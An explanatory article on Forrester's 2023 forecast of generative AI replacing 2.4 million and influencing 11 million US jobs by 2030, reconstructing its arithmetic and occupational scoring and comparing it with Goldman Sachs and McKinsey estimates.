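# Forrester's 2023 forecast of generative AI's effect on US jobs

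## What Forrester forecast and how the figures fit together

On 30 August 2023, the American research firm Forrester forecast that generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, would replace about 2.4 million US jobs by 2030. It also expected generative AI to influence about 11 million jobs. These jobs would continue, but the people in them would use the technology every day.

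Forrester sells companies subscriptions that include reports, forecasts and advice from its analysts. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the firm had more than 1,700 client companies at the end of 2025, with contracts worth an average of $160,000 a year. It sells to 11 executive roles in large companies, including chief information officer and chief marketing officer. Its typical reader is therefore an employer deciding what software to buy and which staff to train, and the jobs forecast came with advice for such employers. IT World Canada's *AI will influence more jobs than it replaces* reports two of the recommendations, that firms should favour uses of generative AI that assist workers over uses that replace them, and that they should give early pilot tools to workers in the jobs that stand to benefit most.

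The analysts Michael O'Grady and J. P. Gownder presented the forecast in *Generative AI Will Reshape Far More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2023), an episode of Forrester's podcast *What It Means*. O'Grady is a forecaster, and most of the work listed on Forrester's page *Michael O'Grady* concerns how much companies and governments will spend on technology. Gownder is on Forrester's Future of Work team and, according to its page *J. P. Gownder*, has worked for more than a decade on how AI and automation change jobs.

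The full report is behind a paywall. The public can read a short summary (reproduced in beSpacific's *US Generative AI Will Reshape Far More Jobs Than It Eliminates*, 2023), Forrester's podcast notes, a few later blog posts, and articles by journalists who quote the report. The summary contains no numbers. Its message is that "influence will far outweigh job cannibalization".

### What the terms mean

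In *Ignoring Generative AI Will Be A Costly Mistake For Enterprises*, Forrester defined generative AI as technologies that use massive bodies of data to generate new content, often from a prompt in ordinary language. This includes the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It excludes much of what people usually call automation, such as industrial robots, software that follows fixed rules, and AI that sorts or predicts without producing anything new. Forrester forecast the total job losses from generative AI and these other technologies, then gave the losses from generative AI separately, so a reader needs to know which total a number belongs to.

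Forrester counts a job as *replaced*, or lost, when automation takes it over, and as *influenced* when it survives in a changed form. IT World Canada quotes the report as describing this change as "reshaping, retraining, and upskilling existing workers" so that they use generative AI tools in their daily work. For example, technical writers' jobs are replaced if a company stops employing them because software drafts its manuals, while an editor's job is influenced if the editor keeps it and learns to work with the same software.

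Neither term means the same as *exposure*, which is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could affect. Exposure figures are much higher than forecasts of job loss. Techopedia's *Generative AI "will replace 2.5 million jobs in the U.S. by 2030"* quotes a study by the University of Pennsylvania and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. All of those workers might keep their jobs. O'Grady made a similar distinction on an earlier Forrester podcast about automation in the five largest economies of western Europe. He argued that whether a job goes depends both on its automation potential (how easily machines could do the work) and on likelihood, since somebody must have the money to automate it and a commercial product that can do so must exist. In announcing the European forecast, Forrester put 49 million jobs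 at risk but expected only 12 million to disappear by 2040.

Gross job loss counts the jobs that disappear, and net job loss subtracts new jobs from that count. Forrester once forecast that automation would displace 24.7 million US jobs and create 14.9 million in the decade to 2027, a net loss of 9.8 million. The firm's wording has not always been consistent. The headline of its *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025* used "replace" for the net figure, although the text below it forecast that 16% of jobs would be replaced and 9% created.

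The 2023 figures are best read as gross job losses, since neither Forrester's public notes nor the press accounts subtract any new jobs from them. Visionary Marketing's *AI Job Impact in the US* (2026), an interview with Gownder about the successor forecast, calls that forecast's 6% a "net" loss. But Forrester's own post about that forecast, *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, mentions only jobs lost to AI and automation and describes the losses as permanent.

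A forecast by occupation also needs a description of what people in each occupation do. The standard American source is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the skills and tasks in each occupation. Visionary Marketing reports that O\*NET covers more than 800 job categories and that the successor forecast is based on it.

### The arithmetic

Forrester expected automation and AI of every kind to replace 4.9% of US jobs by 2030, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI and the Future of Work* (2023), which quotes the report at length. Techopedia gives the yearly pace as 0.6%. The 2.4 million jobs are generative AI's share of the 2030 total, which IT World Canada gives as 30.4% and most other outlets round to 30%.

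According to Forrester's podcast notes, the firm forecast that generative AI would eliminate 2.4 million US jobs, or 1.5% of the total, and influence 11.08 million, or 6.9%. The press accounts put the number of jobs influenced at 4.5 times the number lost. TechSpot reports that Forrester expected generative AI to replace 90,000 jobs in 2023, or 9.3% of all the jobs the firm expected automation and AI to eliminate that year.

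None of these sources states how many jobs all forms of automation would eliminate, but the published figures are enough to work it out. What follows is a reconstruction, not something Forrester published:

- 2.4 million ÷ 30.4% ≈ 7.9 million jobs lost to all automation and AI by 2030
- 7.9 million ÷ 4.9% ≈ 161 million US jobs in total
- 90,000 ÷ 9.3% ≈ 970,000 jobs lost to all automation and AI in 2023

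The figures are consistent. Dividing the 11.08 million influenced jobs by 6.9% also gives 161 million, so Forrester seems to have used the same base for both percentages. The 1.5% share in the podcast notes matches 30.4% of 4.9%.

| Forecast for 2030 | Jobs | Share of US jobs | Origin of the job count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by all automation and AI | about 7.9 million | 4.9% | reconstruction |
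| of which by generative AI | 2.4 million | 1.5% | Forrester |
| of which by other automation | about 5.5 million | about 3.4% | reconstruction |
| Influenced by generative AI | 11.08 million | 6.9% | Forrester |

Two small mismatches remain. The ratio of 11.08 million to 2.4 million is 4.6, not 4.5, but rounding can explain this, since an unrounded loss of about 2.44 million would give 4.5. The second mismatch is harder to explain. Forrester's later post gives generative AI's share in the 2023 forecast as 29%, and ITP's 2023 article *Is Generative AI really coming for our jobs?* gives "almost 30%". A 29% share would mean roughly 2.3 million lost jobs, so 30.4% fits the published 2.4 million better.

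### Why most of the loss comes from other automation

The 2.4 million jobs and the 30.4% must both be running totals through 2030, although the press accounts do not make clear whether 30.4% is generative AI's share of the losses in 2030 alone or of all losses up to that year. If 2.4 million were the number for 2030 alone, all automation would eliminate 7.9 million jobs that year. That is already the entire 4.9%, which would leave no losses for the previous seven years. The yearly pace also fits a running total, since 970,000 jobs is 0.6% of 161 million, and eight years at that rate, from 2023 through 2030, come to 7.7 million.

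If total losses stay near a million a year and generative AI starts at 9.3% of them, its yearly share must end well above 30.4% for its cumulative share to reach that figure. If the yearly share rises in a straight line, it reaches a little over half of all automation losses in 2030, or about 500,000 jobs that year. Even if the share had jumped in 2024 and then stayed flat, it would have to be about 33% for seven years.

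Generative AI accounts for the smaller part of the forecast because its job losses start low. On these figures, other automation eliminates about 880,000 jobs in 2023 and generative AI eliminates 90,000. On the straight-line path, generative AI does not overtake other automation until the final year. Over the whole period, other automation eliminates about 5.5 million jobs, 70% of the total.

Oddly, if the total stays flat while generative AI's share grows, losses from everything else must shrink. Assuming a straight-line path, they fall from about 880,000 a year to fewer than 500,000. Perhaps Forrester expected generative AI to take over work that older kinds of automation would otherwise have done, or perhaps it forecast the total first and then assigned a rising share to generative AI. The public figures fit either explanation.

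### The 2022 forecast and its own 11 million

Forrester's previous forecast lends some support to the second reading. In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the firm published *Automation Will Take 11 Million US Jobs By 2032*. It forecast a loss of 7% of US jobs, partly offset by more than 9.6 million new ones, for a net loss of under 1.5 million. CRM Buyer's *Forrester Predicts Net Loss of 1.42 Million US Jobs to Automation*, which names Gownder as one of the report's authors, gives more precise figures of 9.63 million jobs created and a net loss of 1.42 million.

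Forrester's earlier forecast of eleven million jobs lost over a decade works out at about 1.1 million a year, and its 2023 forecast at just under a million. The two reports may differ in method and starting year, so the small drop means little. Forrester's overall forecast pace of job loss hardly changed, even though generative AI went from a specialist subject to a mass product between the two reports.

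Both forecasts include a figure of about 11 million jobs, but the similarity is a coincidence. Adding the 2022 report's net loss to its created jobs gives 11.05 million, the number of jobs that all forms of automation would eliminate by 2032. The 11.08 million in the 2023 report is the number of jobs that generative AI alone would change by 2030, with the worker still in place. The 2022 figure is more comparable to the reconstructed 7.9 million of 2023, though the 2023 forecast has a horizon two years shorter.

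The older report also helps clarify what "influenced" means. According to CRM Buyer, Forrester expected technology to take over some task, such as filing expense reports, in 80% of jobs by 2030. The later figure of 6.9% is much smaller, partly because it covers only generative AI, but probably also because Forrester didn't count occasional use of a tool, such as asking a chatbot now and then to tidy up an email.

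### The slow start

Forrester's forecast starts at 90,000 jobs in 2023, or about one US job in 1,800. Forrester chose this low starting point even though, according to BigDATAwire, its report cites a February 2023 survey in which one company in four said it had already replaced a worker with ChatGPT. In the same report, Forrester criticizes "exaggerated forecasts, heart-wrenching anecdotes, general panic".

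Forrester's forecast was cautious because it expected employers to hesitate until certain problems were resolved. According to TechSpot, Forrester expected modest job losses over the first couple of years, while disputes over intellectual property, copyright and plagiarism were being settled. Forrester also warned that the systems could produce "coherent nonsense" and that the public might turn against them, as it had over AI-made artwork in a television series and in Dungeons & Dragons books. In *Spend On Generative AI Will Grow 36% Annually To 2030*, a Forrester blog post from 11 September 2023 about software spending, O'Grady listed similar problems: unclear regulation, open questions about intellectual property, ethics and bias, and "hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. O'Grady wrote that these would hold back adoption and productivity in the short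 term, but that the technology would then advance because it was useful.

These obstacles to use explain why the losses might come late, but not why they would stay small once employers trust the tools. The public sources don't give the path of losses between 2023 and 2030, but the forecasts of 90,000 jobs lost in 2023 and 2.4 million in total by 2030 narrow down the timing. If yearly losses grew at a constant rate, they would have to grow about 33% a year to reach that total. (That is close to the 36% in O'Grady's spending forecast, though nothing public connects the two.) At that rate, about 580,000 jobs would be lost by the end of 2026. If yearly losses instead rose by the same amount each year, the figure would be about 720,000. Either way, at least 70% of the forecast loss would fall in the four years from 2027 to 2030.

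## How occupations were scored and which were judged most exposed

Forrester appears to have built its national totals from ratings of individual occupations. Its analysts divided the workforce into occupations, rated each for automation potential and generative AI influence, and converted the two ratings into numbers of jobs replaced or influenced by 2030. This account is reconstructed from Forrester's public pages, press accounts and passages quoted by readers of the report.

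### From ratings to job losses

Gownder described the first two steps to Visionary Marketing while discussing the successor forecast. He and O'Grady compare the skills and tasks in each of O\*NET's 800-odd job categories with what AI can do now and what they expect it to do. They forecast more losses in occupations where AI affects more of the skills and tasks.

Forrester probably also used O\*NET in 2023, judging by indirect evidence. Its earlier report *Future Jobs* had already sorted more than 800 official occupations into 12 types of worker. The 2023 report mentions "poets, lyricists, and creative writers", the title of a single O\*NET occupation. A Forrester forecast for advertising agencies, released two months earlier, relies on a factor called originality, which is one of the abilities O\*NET defines.

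The two ratings, automation potential and generative AI influence, measure different things. In an earlier Forrester forecast, *Twenty-Five Percent Of Europe-5 Jobs Are At Risk From Automation*, the jobs most at risk are routine ones that follow precise instructions and need little judgment or human contact. Automation potential in the 2023 forecast probably means something similar. Influence depends on how much of the work suits a language model. O'Grady's examples of such work, in Forrester's podcast notes, include writing, mathematics, memorization and critical thinking. A packing job can therefore be easy to automate but almost unaffected by generative AI, while a novelist's job is hard to automate but heavily influenced by it.

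The technical writer Tom Johnson reproduces the report's chart of the two ratings in *Forrester Report, Coding jobs, Hyper-personalization, RFPs, Call center replacement* (2023). The chart, titled "Influence And Automation Potential Together Yield Job Losses", puts technical writers in the quadrant where both ratings are high. By this logic, generative AI replaces jobs that rate high on both scales, while jobs with high influence but low automation potential change and survive.

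Ratings alone don't give a number of jobs lost by 2030, because a person may keep a job for years after machines could do it. Forrester's other forecasts suggest what share of the jobs at risk it expects to be lost. In its advertising forecast, according to HR Dive, about a third of agency jobs are at risk by 2030 but only 7.5% disappear, or between a fifth and a quarter of those at risk. The share is also about a quarter in its European forecast, though the match may be a coincidence because the forecasts cover very different periods (about seven years for advertising and twenty for Europe).

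The analysts also assumed that job losses would start slowly, rather than deriving this from their model. The passage that Johnson quotes about modest losses over the first two years begins "In our model, we assume". MediaPost's *Nearly One-Third Of Ad Agency Jobs Will Be "At Risk" From Automation* quotes nearly the same sentence from the advertising forecast, which suggests that Forrester used one model for both forecasts.

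Forrester has not disclosed the weights it gives to different skills and tasks, so nobody outside the firm can recompute an occupation's score. It also has not published its adoption curve, which is how quickly it expects employers to take up the technology each year. The public sources give no error range, so a reader can't tell whether a loss of 1.5 million or 4 million jobs would contradict the forecast of 2.4 million.

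### Technical writers and editors

Forrester scores both technical writers and editors high on influence because they spend their days reading and writing. But it rates technical writing as easier to automate, so it expects technical writers to lose jobs and editors to keep theirs.

Johnson points out that the report never explains this difference. A possible explanation comes from Forrester's *Advertising Agencies In The US Will Automate 7.5% Of Jobs By 2030*, in which originality lowers a job's automation potential more than any other factor. O\*NET defines originality as the ability to come up with unusual or clever ideas, or to find creative ways to solve a problem.

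O\*NET's current profiles fit this explanation, although they may differ from the edition available in 2023. O\*NET OnLine's *Technical Writers* lists 14 abilities, and originality is not among them. "Thinking creatively" ranks twelfth of 18 work activities for technical writers, but fourth for editors in *Editors*, a profile that uses the same categories. Technical writers follow set standards of order, style and terminology, and 76% of those who answered O\*NET's survey said that repeating the same tasks was extremely important in their job. Editors' tasks in O\*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* include planning the contents of publications, discussing changes with authors and supervising reporters.

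Johnson's own guesses are similar. Technical documentation has a plain style and follows templates, and its writers mostly explain information that other people created. Editing involves more taste and judgment.

The boundary between the two occupations is less clear than their scores suggest. O\*NET's technical writers also edit other people's material, and its job titles for editors include "technical editor". Two people who do nearly the same work could therefore fall on opposite sides of Forrester's line because of their titles. Johnson also notes that a single score covers all technical writers, though a senior one may spend most of the week on strategy while a junior one mainly edits and publishes.

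### The occupations most likely to go

The report lists technical writers, social science research assistants, proofreaders and copywriters among the jobs "more likely to be lost", according to the passage BigDATAwire quotes. Forrester expects generative AI to reshape the work of editors, authors, poets and lyricists. Schwartz, in *What Jobs Are Most at Risk From Generative AI Automation* (2023), includes computer programmers in this second group. In the podcast notes, Gownder names programmers and technical writers as the workers most likely to be "impacted", which could mean that their jobs are lost or reshaped.

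Proofreaders are perhaps the easiest case to understand. The main tasks O\*NET OnLine lists for *Proofreaders and Copy Markers* are marking errors in grammar, spelling and layout, checking that someone has corrected them, and comparing figures with an original. These tasks all have fairly definite right answers, and most of the material is text.

These writing occupations got most of the attention, but they can account for only a small part of the 2.4 million jobs forecast to be lost to generative AI. The United States had 56,400 technical writers in 2024, according to O\*NET OnLine, so even if all of them lost their jobs, they would make up 2.3% of that total. Office and administrative jobs, such as those of clerks and administrative assistants, make up nearly half of all forecast losses, IT Business reports. That is a little under 1.2 million jobs if the share refers to losses from generative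 AI, or almost 4 million if it refers to losses from all automation.

Employers can automate a job without dismissing anyone. IT Business notes that Forrester expected automation to fill some jobs that employers struggle to hire for, such as frontline work.

The advertising forecast has a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Forrester expected US agencies to lose 32,000 jobs to automation by 2030, nearly a third of them to generative AI. Clerical, secretarial and administrative roles account for 28% of the losses linked to generative AI, sales and related roles for 22%, and market research for 18%. HR Dive also reports that the agency jobs generative AI influences most, such as editing, writing and programming, tend to be harder to automate. If the same holds across the economy, it would help explain why Forrester expected many more jobs to change than to disappear.

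The advertising forecast describes writers as hard to automate and expects creative roles to make up a growing share of agency staff. Yet two months later, Forrester listed copywriters, the writers agencies typically employ, among the jobs likely to be lost. The later report may have rated copywriters separately from other writers, or the analysts may have changed their minds.

### Education and income

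In Forrester's forecast, generative AI has more influence on the jobs of more educated workers, whereas earlier waves of automation mainly threatened routine work, much of it in factories and offices. Techopedia reports an influence level of 2.7% for about 36 million workers with only a high school diploma, and of 16% to 21% for about 64 million workers with degrees. According to the podcast notes, Gownder said this is because college-educated people tend to do work that large language models are good at. He expected the largest effects in the legal profession, IT and other professional services. The forecast shows very little influence in transportation, warehousing, construction, agriculture and manufacturing.

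A chart in Tech.co's *AI Will Replace 2.4 Million US Jobs by 2030* gives 78% for legal occupations, 61% for science and 57% for administrative work. These figures are probably influence levels, although Tech.co describes them as jobs lost.

Influence also rises with pay, then falls among the highest earners. Influence on jobs that pay less than $60,000 a year is half that on jobs that pay $90,000 or more. Many of the highest earners are managers, whose work, in Forrester's view, depends on "AI-proof skills like human judgment, empathy, and leadership". Technical writers, with a median salary of $91,670 in 2024, are close to the peak of influence.

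BigDATAwire reports that job losses peak lower down the pay scale, among mid-level jobs with mid-level wages. One would expect this if a loss requires both ratings to be high, since much office work involves text and is routine.

### What counts as an influenced job

The education figures can be used to check what Forrester's 11.08 million influenced jobs represent. The following reconstruction multiplies each education group's influence level by its number of workers.

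| Education | Workers | Influence level | Workers × level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma only | 36 million | 2.7% | 0.97 million |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 64 million | 16% to 21% | 10.2 to 13.4 million |
| Sum | 100 million | | 11.2 to 14.4 million |

The figures do not match exactly. Even the low end of the sum is slightly above 11.08 million, and the sum leaves out about 61 million of the roughly 161 million jobs in Forrester's base. Many of the omitted workers presumably attended college without earning a bachelor's degree. If the influence level for the omitted jobs were only 2.7%, they would add 1.6 million and raise the low end to 12.9 million.

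One possible reason is that the influence levels include jobs that generative AI replaces. Technical writers, for example, have a high influence level, and Forrester still expects many of their jobs to be lost. Adding the 2.4 million replaced jobs to the 11.08 million gives 13.5 million, which is above the new low end. But this explanation works only if the 61 million missing workers have an average influence level of 3.7% or less, which seems low because it is barely above the level for people who never went to college.

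Still, the sum is close enough to suggest that Forrester multiplied influence levels by numbers of workers. If so, the 11.08 million is probably a sum of fractions of jobs, not a count of everyone whose work generative AI affects. At an influence level of 60%, for example, 100 editors would count as 60 influenced jobs, even if all 100 changed how they worked.

The total could also be a count of whole jobs, because it would be the same if 60 of the 100 editors passed some threshold of heavy use and the other 40 counted as zero. Fractions of jobs are the simpler reading of a percentage "level". But Forrester's definition of influence, in which a worker retrains to use the tools every day, sounds more like a description of whole jobs.

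In its post about the successor forecast, Forrester expects AI to "strongly" influence 20% of jobs and calls this a nearly fourfold increase on 2023. But 20% is only 2.9 times the 2023 forecast's 6.9%, so the two forecasts may not measure the same thing.

### From tasks to whole jobs

The method's main weakness is that it draws conclusions about jobs from judgments about tasks. Analysts can judge which tasks AI could perform, but an employer has to decide whether to keep a person who also does other things. Gownder makes the same point, that "workflows and tasks aren't jobs", in his post on the successor forecast.

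O\*NET lists 15 tasks for technical writers, and at least four depend on contact with people or products: interviewing engineers, observing production, studying mockups and product samples, and conferring with customers and plant executives about what to publish. Software that drafts a manual does none of this. Johnson suspects that Forrester had in mind engineers who use AI to write the documentation themselves. In that case, the technical writer's job would disappear even though no machine could do all of it.

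If software saved each of a company's eight writers a quarter of their time, six could produce the same amount of documentation. The company might then cut two jobs, or it might keep all eight writers and document more products. The task ratings are identical in both cases, so a forecaster can't use them to predict which will happen.

Forrester presumably forecasts far fewer jobs lost than jobs at risk to account for this, and the size of that reduction greatly affects the result. If Forrester had excluded half of the at-risk agency jobs instead of about three quarters, its forecast loss would have been about 17% instead of 7.5%. Gownder's experience with clients supports a large reduction. He told Visionary Marketing that a company needs 18 to 24 months to set up an AI system that can do a dismissed worker's tasks, "if it works at all". This is a reason to expect delay and some failures,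 but it doesn't establish how large the reduction should be.

Research on other O\*NET-based forecasts gives further reason for caution. Sampson, of Brigham Young University, compared the widely cited 2017 model by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, and Sampson's own 2021 model, with later changes in how automated jobs were. There was a negative correlation between how automated jobs were and how much their automation later changed. Part of this could be a statistical effect, since an unusually high score in a noisy survey tends to be lower the next time. The study also concerns automation within jobs, not employment, and neither model is Forrester's. But it suggests that forecasters can't assume automation will advance fastest in the jobs that are already most automated.

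Johnson found Forrester's forecast "depressing and frustrating" in 2023, but in *The Emerging Picture of a Changed Profession* (2026), he argued that AI was augmenting technical writers, as Forrester had expected it to do for editors, instead of replacing them.

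## How the press reported it and how it compares with Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

Journalists mostly agreed on Forrester's main figures but disagreed about whether they were good news. The Register, a British technology news site, stressed that other kinds of automation would eliminate more jobs than generative AI. TechSpot called the forecast "slightly" good news because the losses were lower than many others had predicted. Schwartz, in *What Jobs Are Most at Risk From Generative AI Automation*, also thought that dire predictions of job losses might be exaggerated. Tech.co, by contrast, warned white-collar workers that AI threatened their jobs.

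Forrester's report could support both alarming and reassuring coverage. TechSpot notes that one part is titled "Let's Be Clear: Generative AI is Coming After White Collar Jobs". Forrester also warned that some people would lose jobs they needed, with social problems like those of the Rust Belt, the American region that lost much of its heavy industry. But it expected only 4.9% of jobs to be lost by 2030, while 36% of workers in a survey that Gownder cited on Forrester's podcast feared losing theirs to automation or AI within ten years.

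The forecast reached a political audience on 13 September 2023, two weeks after it came out. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had invited Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and others to a closed meeting on AI policy. The Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado said that some of the guests worried about humanity losing control of AI, but that many lawmakers had more immediate concerns about jobs and misinformation. Its only figure on jobs was Forrester's 2.4 million by 2030, and it left out the 11 million influenced jobs. Another version, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023), doesn't mention Forrester.

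### Errors in the coverage

Some of the errors are trivial, such as Techopedia's use of 2.5 million in its headline and 2.4 million in its text. A worse one is on Forrester's own website, where *Tech CEOs Descend On Capitol Hill For Closed-Door Artificial Intelligence Meeting*, a short notice about the Associated Press story, dates the 2.4 million job losses to 2023 instead of 2030, the year in the story.

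Tech.co made the same mistake with other figures. It wrote that generative AI would influence 11 million jobs "by 2023". It also read the percentages in its chart, such as 78% for legal and 57% for administrative work, as the shares of jobs that could become obsolete by then. Forrester's forecast for 2023 was 90,000 jobs lost.

Even with the date changed to 2030, these percentages are too high to match Forrester's forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 18.5 million office and administrative jobs in the United States in May 2023 (*18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023*, 2024), and 57% of them would be 10.5 million. It also counted 1,240,630 legal jobs, excluding self-employed lawyers, and 78% of those would be almost a million. The losses in these two groups of occupations would total 11.5 million, while Forrester expected generative AI to replace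 2.4 million jobs in the whole economy.

The percentages are unlikely to be influence levels given the same counts, though they look more like them. Forrester's education figures suggest that it got its 11.08 million influenced jobs by multiplying influence levels by numbers of workers. If it did, and the percentages were influence levels, office and legal workers alone would exceed that total, which also includes programmers, teachers and scientists.

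The chart more likely showed generative AI's share of the jobs that each group would lose to automation. On this reading, generative AI would account for 78 of every 100 legal jobs lost to automation. This reading is inferred, but Forrester did report generative AI's share of automation losses for the whole economy and for advertising agencies.

The figures are also consistent with office and administrative jobs making up nearly half of the 2.4 million. If generative AI causes 57% of the group's losses to all automation, those losses would total about 2.1 million, or 11% of its jobs. If the group instead made up nearly half of the losses to all automation, generative AI would replace about 2.2 million office jobs, leaving only about 200,000 of the 2.4 million for all other occupations.

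Tech.co also wrote that people who earn more than $90,000 are the most likely to have their jobs replaced, which confuses generative AI's influence on jobs with job loss. Official pay data support BigDATAwire's account, in which job losses are greatest lower on the pay scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the average wage in office and administrative work at $47,940, compared with a national average of $65,470.

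### What Goldman Sachs's 300 million means

*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023), by Hatzius, Briggs and other economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said that generative AI could "expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs to automation". It did not forecast that those jobs would disappear. Forrester's report quoted the paper correctly, according to BigDATAwire. TechSpot changed "expose" to "affect", and Tech.co described the 300 million jobs as "lost" and wrote that they "dwarfed" Forrester's 2.4 million.

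Like Forrester, Goldman Sachs's economists built up their estimate for jobs from individual tasks, and they published most of their method. They judged that generative AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O\*NET, including processing information, scheduling, and checking documents against rules. O\*NET rates the difficulty of each activity from 1 to 7, and the economists assumed that AI could manage tasks up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They therefore assumed that it could not analyse the cost of medical care in all US hospitals, which is a level 6 task.

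For each of more than 900 occupations, they then calculated what share of the work AI could do, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. They assumed that AI could not automate any occupation in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. In the US, this gave an exposure of 46% for office and administrative work, 44% for legal work and 6% for construction, with an average of about 25%. (Tech.co's figures for *obsolete* legal and administrative jobs are thus higher than Goldman Sachs's figures for legal and administrative *tasks* that AI could do.)

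To get from tasks to jobs, Hatzius and colleagues used a simple rule, which they called an illustration:

- **Substituted:** AI could do at least 50% of the job's weighted tasks. This covers 7% of US employment.
- **Complemented:** AI could do 10% to 49% of the tasks. This covers 63%.
- **Unaffected:** AI could do less than 10% of the tasks. This covers 30%.

The 300 million comes from the exposure figures, before this rule is applied. The economists extended their American and European results to the rest of the world, adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming no effect on farming in emerging economies. The total adds up parts of jobs, so four clerks who each have a quarter of their work exposed count as one full-time job, though all four may stay employed.

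The 7% is therefore the figure to compare with Forrester's 2.4 million. It comes to about 11 million of the 161 million US jobs in Forrester's base. The economists expected most of these workers to find new jobs, so the 11 million is a gross loss, as Forrester's figure seems to be.

The Goldman Sachs paper describes what would happen if generative AI "delivers on its promised capabilities". Hatzius and colleagues thought this was uncertain enough to leave the results out of the bank's main economic forecasts. Forrester's forecast gave a number of jobs and a date, while Goldman Sachs gave neither for its 7% figure.

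### McKinsey's 30% of hours and 12 million transitions

The consulting firm McKinsey forecast in July 2023 that by 2030 automation could take over tasks accounting for about 30% of the hours Americans work, and that 12 million workers would have to change occupation. Reporters often cited these figures alongside Forrester's. *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says* (Confino, 2023) attributed the 12 million moves to generative AI, but both figures also reflect other causes.

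FOX 10 Phoenix's *Accelerated adoption of AI could automate 30% of Americans' work hours* quotes the exact figures from McKinsey's report: 21.5% of hours could be automated without generative AI, and 29.5% with it. Generative AI therefore accounts for only 8 percentage points of the 30% in the headline.

McKinsey's 30% measures work hours automated, not jobs lost. Unlike Goldman Sachs's exposure figures, it allows for the time employers take to adopt a technology. It comes from a midpoint scenario, the average of an early and a late path of adoption.

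McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute (2023), counts a transition for each job that a shrinking occupation is expected to lose, on net, by 2030. If machines replaced 100,000 workers in an occupation while growing demand created 60,000 new jobs in it, McKinsey would count 40,000 transitions. Forrester would presumably count 100,000 jobs replaced.

An occupation can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. McKinsey's *The future of work in America* lists e-commerce, remote work, ageing, rising incomes, education levels, infrastructure spending and the move to net-zero emissions among the factors behind its estimates. Chui (2023), a partner at the institute, wrote that more than 80% of the moves between occupations would come from customer service, food service, manufacturing and office support. Generative AI can do much of the work in customer service and offices, but it is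 less likely to be why a cook or a machine operator changes occupation.

Twelve million occupation changes over the eight years to 2030 would be 1.5 million a year, which is not unusually high. beSpacific's *Generative AI and the future of work in America* reproduces McKinsey's finding that 8.6 million Americans changed occupation between 2019 and 2022, 50% more than in the previous three years. That implies about 5.7 million changes in those earlier years, or 1.9 million a year. McKinsey (2024) later described the projected US figure as in line with the norm before the pandemic.

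McKinsey and Forrester largely agreed on who would be affected. McKinsey expected generative AI to improve the work of scientists, engineers, lawyers, creative workers and business professionals more than to eliminate their jobs.

### The forecasts side by side

The table converts each figure to US jobs where the definitions allow it. The conversions are reconstructions that use Forrester's base of 161 million jobs.

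| Figure | Region | Unit | Period | Technologies | Gross or net | In US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 2.4 million | US | jobs replaced | 2023 to 2030 | generative AI | gross | 2.4 million (1.5%) |
| Goldman Sachs, 300 million | world | exposed work, in full-time jobs | no date | generative AI | neither | not a count of jobs lost; US exposure of 25% is about 40 million jobs' worth of work |
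| Goldman Sachs, 7% | US | jobs substituted | ten years, starting when about half of businesses have adopted | generative AI | gross | about 11 million |
| McKinsey, 30% | US | hours worked | to 2030 | all automation | neither | not a count of jobs lost; about 47 million jobs' worth of work, 13 million of it added by generative AI |
| McKinsey, 12 million | US | occupational transitions | to 2030 | all automation, plus other causes | net within each occupation | 12 million moves, not all due to AI |

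In Tech.co's comparison, Goldman Sachs's number is 125 times as large as Forrester's. A like-for-like comparison is about 11 million jobs against 2.4 million, or a little under five times as many. McKinsey's 12 million transitions are most comparable to the 7.9 million jobs that Forrester seems to have expected *all* automation to replace. McKinsey's figure is about one and a half times as large, but the comparison is loose because McKinsey includes causes other than automation and subtracts new jobs within each occupation.

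Adoption speed could explain the whole gap between Forrester and Goldman Sachs. Forrester's forecast ends in 2030, while Goldman Sachs's 7% is the total job loss over ten years, starting only when about half of businesses use generative AI. If that period began in January 2029 and the losses came at an even pace, about 2.3 million jobs would be gone by the end of 2030, almost exactly Forrester's number. A start in January 2027 would give 4.5 million, and one in January 2023 would give 9 million.

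Hatzius and colleagues did not say when the ten years would begin, but they noted that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer each started about 20 years after the invention. If generative AI were that slow, the ten years would not begin until the 2040s, and even Forrester's 2.4 million jobs would look high for 2030. Goldman Sachs later forecast that AI would start to measurably affect US economic output in 2027.

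Under the 50% rule, every job in an occupation disappears if AI can do 51% of the work, and none do if it can do 49%. A small change in what AI can do could therefore move a large occupation, such as general office clerks, across the 50% threshold. Forrester seems to have been more cautious, since it expected only about a quarter of the jobs at risk to disappear in its advertising and European forecasts.

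The forecasts differ even more on how many jobs will change without disappearing. Goldman Sachs put the figure at 63% of US jobs, or about 100 million, which is nine times Forrester's 11 million. They differ mostly because Goldman Sachs counted any job in which AI could do a tenth of the work, while Forrester counted only jobs in which workers would use it daily.

### How the rival estimates have changed

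McKinsey's latest estimate is close to its old one but covers a longer period. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that 11 million workers in declining occupations, or about 7% of employees, may need to move over the decade to 2035. That is about 1.1 million a year, compared with 1.5 million in the 2023 report. Their estimates range from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much it reduces the demand for workers.

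In the same study, Ramírez and colleagues estimated that automation could reduce the demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, while economic growth and spending on AI could create demand for more than 40 million. A journalist could therefore use the same model to report 36 million jobs lost, a net gain of 4 million, or 11 million workers changing jobs, depending on what they counted.

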